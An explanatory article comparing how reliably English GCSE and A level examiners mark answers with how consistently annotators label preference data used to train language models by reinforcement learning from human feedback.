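# What exam marking reliability teaches about human feedback used to train AI

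## How exams are marked and how human feedback trains a model

Marking reliability is the extent to which a piece of work would get the same score if someone else marked it, or if the same person marked it again. Exam boards, the organisations that set and mark public exams, have measured it for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay people, called annotators, to compare or rate what a language model writes, then train the model on those judgments. Annotators and examiners do much the same job. Both read open-ended work, apply written instructions that cannot cover every case, and record judgments that other people treat as measurements.

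The exams in this comparison are mostly England's GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18. Four exam boards run them, and the regulator Ofqual oversees the boards. Ofqual (2025) counted more than 17 million scripts from the summer 2025 exams, where a script is one candidate's written answers to one paper. The boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark the scripts and issued about 6.5 million results.

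### One answer, from mark scheme to grade

Examiners mark an answer to an eight-mark GCSE question using a mark scheme, a set of instructions that sets out what earns marks on an item (a single exam question). Exam boards typically begin writing papers and mark schemes more than a year before the exam.

The principal examiner usually writes both the paper and the mark scheme, and is responsible for the standard of marking on that paper. Cambridge International, a board that uses the same ranks, also expects its principal examiners to run the training meetings, re-mark samples of other examiners' work and recommend grade thresholds. Team leaders rank below the principal examiner and also mark scripts. Cambridge International expects them to keep a group of assistant examiners to one standard by re-marking samples, reporting back on consistency, giving advice and passing problems up. Assistant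 examiners, whom many boards simply call examiners, mark their allocation and supervise nobody. *Examiners*, a guide from the boards' Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), lists two ranks above the principal examiner, a chief examiner responsible for the whole qualification and a chair of examiners responsible for the subject.

Most of these examiners teach or used to teach. On average, they have 20 years of teaching experience and 10 of examining, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

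After an exam, the principal examiner and team leaders meet to read candidates' answers. Ofqual's *Quality of Marking* (2014), which describes this process, reports that the meeting takes two or three days for on-screen marking and one day for marking on paper. The senior examiners agree a "definitive mark" for each of a selection of answers and amend the mark scheme if the answers show that it needs changing. They then set aside some of the marked answers for training and others for checking. In the next stage, called standardisation, examiners practise applying the mark scheme to answers from that selection and discuss the differences with their team leader. They must then mark a further set to the required standard before they start live marking.

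Meanwhile, staff have cut the spines off the scripts and scanned them. *Inside the exams factory*, Dickens's account for the newspaper Schools Week, describes machines that digitise four million sheets an hour. Nine in ten examiners now mark online, typically single questions instead of whole papers. So the eight-mark answer goes to one examiner, who marks many answers to the same question in a row, and the next answer in the script may go to someone else. None of the examiners knows the candidate's name or school. Splitting scripts also weakens the halo effect, in which an examiner's opinion of a candidate's earlier answers affects the mark for a later one.

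If the examiner awards 6, in most cases nobody else will read that answer before results day. The boards monitor the examiner, and trust the individual mark because they trust the person who gave it. In on-screen marking they do this mainly with seeds, which are pre-marked answers hidden in the examiner's normal work. The examiner's mark on a seed has to fall within a tolerance, the distance from the definitive mark that still counts as acceptable. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) gives the example of an eight-mark item with a definitive mark of 6 and a tolerance of one mark, where 5, 6 and 7 all pass. A one-mark item would probably have no tolerance. Ofqual allows a tolerance because examiners may legitimately differ, so two equally good answers can get 5 and 7 when the system is working as designed.

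Examiners who mark on paper send samples of their marking to a more senior colleague for checking. When teachers mark coursework themselves, the board moderates it by checking a sample from the school and adjusting the marks if they are too strict or too generous.

After marking, software adds up the item marks and the board decides how many marks each grade requires. According to *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), boards first use statistics to compare this year's candidates with earlier ones and find potential boundaries. Senior examiners then read scripts on and around those marks and compare them with the previous year's work at the same grade. The boundaries change from year to year with the difficulty of the paper. Once they are set, converting a total into a grade requires no judgment.

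A school that doubts a result can ask for a review, in which an independent reviewer looks for errors in the original marking. Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026) warns that the mark can go down as well as up. For summer 2025, *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools challenged 4.6% of grades and that boards changed 1.1% of all grades as a result, or roughly 24% of those challenged. Neither the 1.1% nor the 24% is the error rate of English exams, because schools choose which grades to challenge and nobody reviewed the other 95%. At GCSE, schools most often challenged grade 3, one short of the grade 4 that many courses and employers want.

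### One response, from label to reward

Suppose someone asks a language model to explain the tides to a ten-year-old. The developer collects two responses, either from the same model or from two different ones. An annotator reads both and picks the better one according to written guidelines. The recorded choice is called a preference label, and the pair of responses is called the item. In some projects, annotators instead rank several responses or rate a single one.

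*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia collected more than 40,000 such items. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and they could search the web but not consult a language model. The team then kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart, and averaged the scores for the remaining pairs. Each item therefore had at least three readings, whereas an exam answer usually gets one. The project could also discard items on which its annotators disagreed, which no exam board can do with exam answers.

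People cannot read every response that a model produces in training, so the developer trains a substitute. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

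$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that people choose answer A over answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Conversely, if people would choose A three times out of four, the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against treating the result as an absolute measuring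 device. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change it. A reward of 6 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas 6 out of 8 on an exam item has the meaning that the mark scheme gives it.

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm typically maximises average reward minus a penalty proportional to the model's distance from its starting point, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's responses, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this lets them refine the reward model as well.

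To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that made the method famous, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors helped build a dataset of about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by people, then ranked the model's outputs for 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model did all the marking.

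Much of this has changed since 2022, and preference labels are no longer the only source of rewards. Many developers now write a rubric, a set of criteria, often weighted, for scoring responses (exam boards would call it a mark scheme). A judge model, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person, then checks the response against each criterion. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted sum of the scores on the criteria, a formula given by Shan and Shao (2026) in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model, describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. Instead, the model being trained judges responses itself, using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations.

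All of this still relies on a marker, though a different one, and the choice of marker matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five different judge models in turn, and the choice of judge alone made the results vary substantially.

### Reliability, validity and how to measure agreement

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with another marker or on another occasion. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality that the assessor set out to measure. A marker's scores can be highly reliable but have little validity. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The first annotator would probably give the same answer if shown the same pair of responses next month, so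 repeating the question cannot reveal that the annotator is judging a different quality from the one intended.

Low reliability limits validity, though, because marks that are mostly noise cannot accurately reflect what an exam is meant to measure. *Thomson* (2026), a report on updating large models, applies this distinction to a judge model. It uses the preferences of subject experts to decide whether the judge's scores are valid. The experts cannot be called back for every change of wording or settings, so it first checks reliability without them, by comparing the spread of scores across different responses with the random variation in the judge's scoring. If the random variation is as large as the spread, there is little point in asking an expert.

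The simplest measure of reliability is exact agreement, the percentage of items on which two markers give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

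Two annotators who judge 200 pairs of responses might agree on 75% of them. If each picks the left response half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. If each picks the left response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

| | Each picks left 50% of the time | Each picks left 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick left | 75 pairs | 135 pairs |
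| Both pick right | 75 pairs | 15 pairs |
| They disagree | 50 pairs | 50 pairs |
| Exact agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Kappa is lower in the right-hand column because most of the agreement there comes from a shared habit of choosing the response on the left. Each annotator picks the response on the right 40 times, and the other agrees on only 15 of those. If the developer has shuffled which response appears on which side, that habit is a bias and kappa correctly discounts it. If the left response really was better four times out of five, the low kappa is partly an effect of the lopsided material. Neither kappa nor raw agreement is much use without the other, since raw agreement doesn't reveal the habit, and kappa doesn't show that a quarter of the labels in both columns would change if the other annotator had made them.

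Kappa in this form treats every disagreement as equally bad, which suits a choice between two responses but not a mark out of eight. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 6 against a 3 counts as 9. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two markers to the average expected by chance.

Wang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89 for the Nvidia data, which sounds like near-unanimity. It describes the labels that survived the clean-up, however, and the team itself gives the filtering part of the credit. It would be wrong to read 0.89 as the agreement between two annotators fresh from the job. The weighting matters here as well. Two annotators who score a pair −1 and +1 are close together on the scale and cost the statistic little, yet they disagree about which response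 is better, and that is the one fact that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. (The team left pairs that averaged out to a tie out of its reward model training.)

The intraclass correlation coefficient suits marks on a long scale and more than two markers. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. If the quality of a set of essays has a variance of 16 and the examiners' inconsistency adds 4, the coefficient is 16/20, or 0.80. Suppose some examiners are also consistently harsher than others, and these differences in severity add another 4. The version of the coefficient that measures whether examiners give the same marks then falls to 16/24, or 0.67. Another version measures only whether they put the essays in the same order with the same spacing, so it excludes severity and stays at 0.80.

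The coefficient also depends on how much the essays vary in quality. If examiners with the original inconsistency and no differences in severity mark a set with a quality variance of only 4, the coefficient drops to 0.50, although they mark exactly as well as before. This complicates comparisons between exams and AI feedback. A national exam draws scripts from across the ability range, while an annotator may spend the day comparing pairs of responses that are both quite good. A lower coefficient for annotators could therefore mean that they mark less well or just that the responses they compare are closer in quality.

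### Where the two processes part

A candidate's grade depends on a sum of marks. If twenty items each have an independent marking error of typically one mark (a standard deviation of 1), the total is typically off by about 4.5 marks rather than 20, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Marking by item helps keep the errors independent because it spreads a candidate's answers over many examiners. A single examiner who marked the whole script and was one mark too harsh on every item would take off the full 20. Any remaining error affects the grade of a particular candidate, who has a right to ask for a review.

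A reward model estimates what people prefer in general from tens of thousands of labels, so nobody needs to know what score any one response deserved, and one careless choice hardly affects the result. A bias that most annotators share does affect it, and more labels of the same kind only reinforce that bias. If most annotators favour the longer response whatever it contains, the reward model will learn to give longer responses higher scores.

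The next step in training has no equivalent in exams. Candidates study old mark schemes, and teachers coach them to do so, but they sit the paper once and cannot submit a thousand drafts to see which scores best. A language model in training produces many responses, the reward model or judge model scores each one, and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well, including responses whose high scores were mistaken.

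## How often examiners and annotators disagree

### Agreement in exams

Exam boards collect evidence of disagreement as a by-product of checking their examiners. About 5% of the answers an examiner marks on screen are seeds, each of which has a definitive mark that researchers can compare with the examiner's. In *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) analysed 11.8 million seeds from 433 exam components (a component is usually one paper). Rhead and colleagues' 2018 update used 16.4 million marking events, about 99% of them seeds, from 453 components in 19 subjects in the summer 2017 exams.

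Physics examiners rarely miss the definitive mark. The 2016 study lists how many seeds fell at each distance from it, and the shares work out as follows:

| Distance from the definitive mark | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| One mark | 4.7% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| Two marks or more | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Physics seeds marked | 1.33 million | 1.87 million | 2.19 million |

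In 2015 examiners gave one mark too few 52,427 times and one mark too many 50,338 times, so as a group they were neither harsh nor lenient. Most physics questions are worth six marks or fewer and have a fairly objective answer, which limits how much examiners can get wrong.

Across all subjects, exact agreement falls steeply as the maximum mark for an item rises. Rhead and colleagues attribute this to longer questions being more complex and more subjective, but part of the fall is arithmetic. They also found that the typical error is a roughly constant percentage of the maximum mark. If an examiner is typically out by 5%, that is 0.3 of a mark on a six-mark item, which usually rounds to zero. On a 30-mark essay it is 1.5 marks, so exact agreement is unusual even though the marking is proportionally just as good.

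Comparing items with the same maximum mark avoids this problem. For six-mark items, Rhead and colleagues found exact agreement rates between 46% and 75% in the international literature. England's rates in seven subjects, including physics, history and English language, fell broadly within that range, with geography near the bottom. Agreement to within one mark ranged from 87% to 98% abroad and was as high or higher in England. England's rates changed little between 2013 and 2017.

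These rates depend on which answers the boards choose as seeds. Blank answers would raise agreement, and deliberately awkward ones would lower it. The definitive mark can also be wrong. Seeding compares an examiner with a mark that senior colleagues have settled, whereas most studies of AI feedback compare two annotators with each other, which is a harder test. If physics examiners give the definitive mark 94.7% of the time and err independently, two of them will both give it on 0.947 × 0.947 = 89.7% of answers. They will occasionally make the same error too, so they should agree about 90% of the time. The drop is larger on a six-mark item. If examiners give the definitive mark 60% of the time and otherwise miss by one mark, equally often in either direction, two of them would agree on only 44% of answers.

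Essays produce the most alarming figures. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) recounts an experiment in which Newstead and Dennis (1994) asked 14 experienced psychology examiners to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first-class mark, and another gave it 50, on the border between second and third class. This is the widest gap among 546 pairs of marks (91 pairs of examiners for each of six scripts), so it doesn't show how much qualified examiners usually disagree.

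A 1971 study by Lucas, which Brooks also describes, is more informative about ordinary marking. During their official marking, six examiners marked the same 44 essay scripts from an Australian biology exam on a scale from 0 to 6. All six gave the same mark to only one script. Examiners were supposed to reserve 0 for answers that were missing or completely irrelevant, yet on 12 scripts one examiner gave 0 and another gave 3.

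### Agreement on preference labels

For several years, the usual agreement rate for AI feedback was about 73%. OpenAI researchers who compared summaries in 2020 agreed with each other at roughly that rate, and so did the annotators who trained InstructGPT two years later. Both groups were judging output from much weaker models than today's.

Newer studies use more specialised annotators and harder material, and their agreement rates are no higher. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by professionals, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Experts who chose at random among win, tie and loss would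 score 56%. Agreement was higher for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and could not call a tie. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The team deliberately made the task hard by discarding reports with obvious factual errors or muddled citations and keeping the two best for each question, because a model learns little from an easy pair.

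In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked reports whose automatic scores were within ten points of each other out of 100. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Only the 63% is comparable with the other figures, because the annotators' judgments were no longer independent after discussion. Agreement was higher for legal answers in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where annotators had a rubric and a double-blind check found about 80% agreement. The check covered about 67 of the 1,331 pairs (5%), so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

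A developer can also raise agreement by choosing easier pairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) contains paired records of AI agents at work, and includes only pairs on which judge models had consistently preferred the same record. Two people then chose between the records and agreed with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task. That is 86% to 93% raw agreement if each side wins about half the time. Judge models had already filtered out the doubtful cases, so the annotators may have been no better than the experts who compared research reports.

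Ties affect disagreement rates almost as much. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair on a five-point scale that included a tie. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, which is better than chance because chance agreement is below 50% when there are more than two options. Many such differences are mild. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' 23.6% of the time, but the two groups chose opposite winners only 9.2% of the time. In the other disagreements, one group had called a tie. If a project forbids ties, annotators who would have called one have to pick a winner, and some of their picks will conflict for no good reason.

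Published agreement figures are also sometimes calculated after the data has been cleaned, as with the weighted kappa of 0.89 for Nvidia's HelpSteer3. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used individual annotations to calculate the same statistic with the disagreements left in, and got 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset. Wang and colleagues report 0.88 for a filtered set of HelpSteer2 preferences. Filtering doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.39 and 0.88, because Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from separate ratings of each response, while annotators for the filtered set compared the responses directly. The lower figures are still the better starting point for estimating how often two annotators disagree.

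### Agreement on ratings and rubric criteria

Annotators who rate one response at a time need to agree on what the numbers mean, but often they don't. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their individual average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores each gave at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings were closer than their scores, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 between each expert's ranking and the group's.

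Rubrics break the judgment into smaller questions, usually whether a response meets a criterion. How well this works depends on the criterion. For *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three raters from the relevant field checked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Pairs of raters agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. The criteria covered specific values, required fields and explicit formatting rules, which left little room for disagreement.

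More demanding criteria can still produce high agreement. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write criteria for multi-page reports. They then asked two more people with the same expertise to repeat 1,127 of the yes-or-no verdicts, and kappa was 0.91. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators decided whether research reports met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. They reached 0.84 over 3,695 decisions, before anyone resolved their differences.

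In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), independent law and finance experts checked the grading rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But when two experts used the criteria to grade model responses on 101 tasks, their kappa was only 0.59. Experts can evidently agree that a criterion is valid but disagree about whether a response meets it.

Physicians also disagreed often when judging cases from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing AI. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two to a case. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, compared with 71.4% for the research reports. But they said yes 77% of the time, and two people who said yes that often at random would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36, lower than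 for the research reports.

### From agreement to accuracy

Preference labels have no definitive mark to check against, so anyone who wants to know how many are wrong has to infer it from agreement. Suppose that every pair has a better response, that each of two annotators picks it with probability $q$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

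$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

With agreement of 73%, $2A - 1$ is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and $q$ is about 0.84, so roughly 16% of the labels are wrong, rather than 27%. When two annotators disagree, only one of them is wrong, so the 27% of pairs with a disagreement contribute wrong labels amounting to 13.5% of all labels. The other 2.6% or so come from pairs where both annotators are wrong and therefore agree, so their error goes unnoticed. By the same formula, 63% agreement implies 75% accuracy, 80% implies 89%, and 90% implies 95%.

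On the assumptions above, each expert would be right about 83% of the time. A model that always picked the better report would therefore match a single expert on about 83% of pairs, and the majority of three experts, which Lv and colleagues used as their label, on about 92%. Both figures are above the 71.4% agreement that they treat as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the experts' preferences.

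The assumptions are generous, however. Pairs are not equally difficult, for a start. Imagine that 46% of pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right and the other 54% are coin tosses. Annotators agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the rest, which again makes 73%. But they are also right on only 73%, and the formula would have said 84%. Provided that annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, varying difficulty puts the true accuracy somewhere between the agreement rate and the formula's answer. Real material does vary. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. (They judged quality by the physicians' own verdicts, which builds in some of the pattern, but a weaker version survived when they left out the verdict they were trying to explain.)

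Shared bias is worse because it can lower accuracy without lowering agreement. Suppose annotators are right 84% of the time on most pairs, but on one pair in five the worse response is longer and 84% of annotators prefer it. Two annotators still agree 73% of the time on both kinds of pair, but accuracy falls from 84% to 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%. The formula can't reveal this drop because it gives the same agreement rate for $q$ and $1 - q$.

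In some pairs, neither response is better. One prompt in MultiPref asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". If 84% of people prefer one version, two annotators drawn at random will agree 73% of the time, and neither is mistaken when they disagree. The formula still returns 0.84, but in this case it measures the size of the majority rather than accuracy.

### Less reliable people or harder tasks

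Annotators might disagree because they are less careful or less well trained than examiners, or because their task is more like marking essays than marking physics. Sorting the figures by what the markers had to decide helps separate these explanations.

| Source | What the markers decided | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether work passes a factual check | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| *ProfBench* | Whether a report meets a criterion | not given | 0.91 |
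| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a report meets a criterion fully, partly or not at all | not given | 0.84 |
| Rhead and colleagues | The mark for a physics exam answer | about 90%, by calculation | not given |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Which legal answer is better, with a rubric | about 80% | not given |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether legal or financial advice meets a criterion | not given | 0.59 |
| Lv and colleagues | Which of two good research reports is better | 71.4% | 0.43 |
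| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work is better, ties allowed | 70.8% | not given |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical response meets a criterion | 77.5% | about 0.36 |

On factual questions, annotators agree at least as often as physics examiners. The closest match to a physics exam is in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), where two graders compared short answers with a reference answer. They agreed on 92.7% of the 96 cases that both felt able to decide, compared with about 90% calculated for physics. The graders had an easier choice, between correct and incorrect, while a physics examiner may have up to seven marks to choose from. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that annotators disagree on other questions simply because they are poor markers.

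Comparing the same people on different material is a fairer test. Lv and colleagues rotated their experts across topics, and kappa was 0.50 for law, 0.48 for science, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. That supports the comparison with essays, but the difference is modest, at about 75% raw agreement for law and 67% for the arts. Experts who compare two long reports on a scientific subject are still judging a long piece of writing as a whole, as Lucas's biology examiners were, and the format seems to matter more than the subject. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders who scored financial models built by AI disagreed about whether someone else could check and maintain the spreadsheet, but rarely about whether the numbers were right.

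The medical data fit the pattern less well. HealthBench physicians answered yes-or-no questions and still had the lowest kappa in the table. Most of the criteria call for a value judgment, even in yes-or-no form. However, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the share of evaluative wording in a criterion, the criterion's length and the response's length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

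It is also possible to work out how examiners would do at the annotators' job. Take examiners whose marks for a varied set of essays have an intraclass correlation of 0.80. If two of them each mark the same two essays, how often will they put the same one ahead? When quality and errors follow normal distributions, the answer depends only on the correlation $\rho$:

$$P(\text{same winner}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

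If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.80, they agree on which essay is better in 80% of pairs. If the essays are closer in quality and the correlation drops to 0.50, the same examiners agree on 67% of pairs. Most of the recent preference figures are between or close to these two values, and the 71.4% for research reports corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. Agreement just above 70% on closely matched pairs is therefore about what competent essay examiners would achieve, and is not evidence of careless annotation.

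The disagreement in MultiPref is harder to explain by close pairs. Jha sorted the comparisons by the gap in quality between the two models, and the expert and crowd verdicts differed on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% from the most widely separated. If close pairs were the main problem, annotators should have agreed more when one model was much better than the other. A better model doesn't win every comparison, and a tie-breaking rule settled many of these verdicts, but the result suggests that taste or carelessness contributed to the disagreement as well as difficulty. Agreement rates alone can't show how much of it was due to carelessness, and none of these studies gave trained examiners and annotators the same items to judge.

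## Why they disagree: mistakes, bias and legitimate differences

### Four sources of disagreement

An agreement rate counts all disagreements the same way, whether they arise because one examiner misread a word or because two experts have different ideas of a good essay. In 2016 the assessment researchers Beth Black and Paul Newton proposed a typology that separates the causes into two kinds of error and two kinds of uncertainty. *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, gives examples of each from English exams.

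A procedural error happens when an examiner doesn't follow the marking procedure. For example, some English language examiners picked the right quality band for an answer but took the mark from the mark scheme for a different question, where that band was worth a different number of marks.

An attentional error is a lapse of concentration. One biology candidate wrote that the blood vasoconstricts (narrows), when in fact the blood vessels do. An examiner scanning for the keyword would give the mark anyway.

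Inferential uncertainty arises when an answer contains too little evidence to establish what the candidate meant. For example, one biology mark scheme asked for "psychological effects", and some examiners accepted a candidate's answer of "mindset" while others didn't.

Definitional uncertainty arises when examiners agree on what a candidate wrote but not on how many marks it deserves, and the mark scheme is too imprecise to settle the question. For example, a candidate asked to name features of fungal cells gave two correct ones and two wrong ones. Some examiners ignored the wrong ones and gave 2 marks, while others took a mark off.

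Marking carefully and following instructions prevent errors but don't remove uncertainty, so Ofqual allows a tolerance. Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) points out that this tolerance doesn't make every mark legitimate, and that exam boards should work to narrow the range of marks through good mark schemes and training.

The distinction matters when a school asks for a review. Under rules introduced in 2016, a reviewer must correct an error but may not replace one legitimate mark with another. If the original examiner gave "mindset" the benefit of the doubt, a stricter reviewer should leave the mark alone. Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reports that reviewers managed to tell errors from legitimate differences in the first summer of the new rules.

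### Ofqual's test of the typology

To test whether the four sources cover every case, Morin and colleagues recruited seven groups of experienced examiners for Ofqual, four in English language and three in biology. A full group had a principal examiner and seven team leaders, all of whom had marked and reviewed the same paper in summer 2016. Each group worked on 100 scripts that schools had sent for review, since these were more likely to contain difficult answers. Every examiner marked 50 scripts from clean copies and reviewed the other 50 with the original marks and annotations visible.

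The researchers then picked out answers with scattered marks and answers whose most common mark differed between marking and reviewing. They took 64 biology answers and 56 English answers to one-day meetings, where the examiners discussed what might have caused the differences. Two researchers used recordings of the meetings to assign each answer to one or more of the four sources, or to a new one if none fitted. A third researcher settled their disagreements.

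They never needed a new category:

| Source of disagreement | Biology (64 answers) | English language (56 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | 21 (33%) | 15 (27%) |
| Attentional error | 23 (36%) | 2 (4%) |
| Inferential uncertainty | 51 (80%) | 35 (63%) |
| Definitional uncertainty | 15 (23%) | 48 (86%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many answers had several sources of disagreement. (A later passage of the study gives 46 instead of 48 for the last figure.) Biology examiners mostly disagreed about what the candidate meant, and English examiners about what counts as quality. In English, 28 answers had both kinds of uncertainty, so even with the lower count, 53 of the 56 answers had at least one kind (35 + 46 − 28). Mistakes alone can therefore explain the disagreement on at most three English answers. In biology, they can explain it on at most 13 of the 64.

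One biology answer received every mark from the bottom of the range to the top. Candidates had to explain why a man with untreated diabetes would have a different level of glycogen, the liver's stored form of sugar, from a healthy man after a meal. The candidate's last sentence was "Glycogen levels would be a lot lower for the healthy man", which is the wrong way round as written but correct if "than" is added before "for the healthy man". The candidate had switched between the two men, so a missing word was plausible, but long sentences, little punctuation and words inserted with an arrow made it hard to be sure.

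An examiner who took the sentence literally would withhold marks, and one who supplied the missing word would award them. Participants described this kind of generosity as "doing a lot of work on behalf of the candidate". Both examiners could have followed the procedure and read every word, so rereading the answer wouldn't necessarily make them agree. A rule that examiners must mark only what is on the page would make them agree, but it would also penalise a candidate who understood diabetes and left out a word, so the marks would become more reliable but not necessarily more valid.

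The percentages come from unusually hard answers, so they don't represent ordinary marking, and the selection probably left out many simple slips. Only about four examiners marked each clean script. If one of them missed a line and the others agreed, the marks weren't scattered and the most common mark didn't change, so the answer was unlikely to be discussed at a meeting. The explanations also have weaknesses, because examiners didn't always remember the marks they had given, and in English they were often reluctant to admit to a mark far from the principal examiner's.

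The typology also passed its test partly because its categories are broad. One English examiner remarked, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway." Others decided from scruffy writing that a candidate was a boy who couldn't be bothered. Morin and colleagues put such shortcuts under inferential uncertainty, which normally covers legitimate differences, although they add that some of the resulting marks might count as errors. But bias needs its own category, because an assumption about essays on football is not a legitimate reading of what a candidate meant.

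### The same sources in a pair of chatbot answers

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to "make this better" and pastes in an email to a landlord about a boiler that broke on 3 March. Response A is short and blunt. Response B is longer and warmer, but it changes the date to 13 March. Annotators comparing the two split evenly, and any of the four sources of disagreement could explain the split.

Some annotators may not have followed the procedure, for example if the guidelines tell them to check facts before style and they went straight to style. The developer should correct or retrain these annotators and discard the affected labels. Others may have meant to check the facts but missed the date. They would change their verdict if someone pointed it out, so they need more time, a second look or software that highlights altered facts. Extra annotators also help, as long as they don't all miss the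 same thing.

A third group noticed the date but disagreed about whether "better" in the request meant shorter, politer or more likely to get the boiler fixed. An examiner can't ask a candidate what an answer meant, but a developer can often resolve this kind of ambiguity by writing a fuller prompt or letting annotators flag the request as unclear.

Even annotators who agree that the tenant wanted a quick repair might disagree about whether a better tone makes up for a wrong date that the tenant could fix in seconds. A clearer prompt wouldn't resolve this, so the developer has to either decide how much each quality counts and put that in the guidelines, or accept that users differ and record how the annotators split instead of a single winner.

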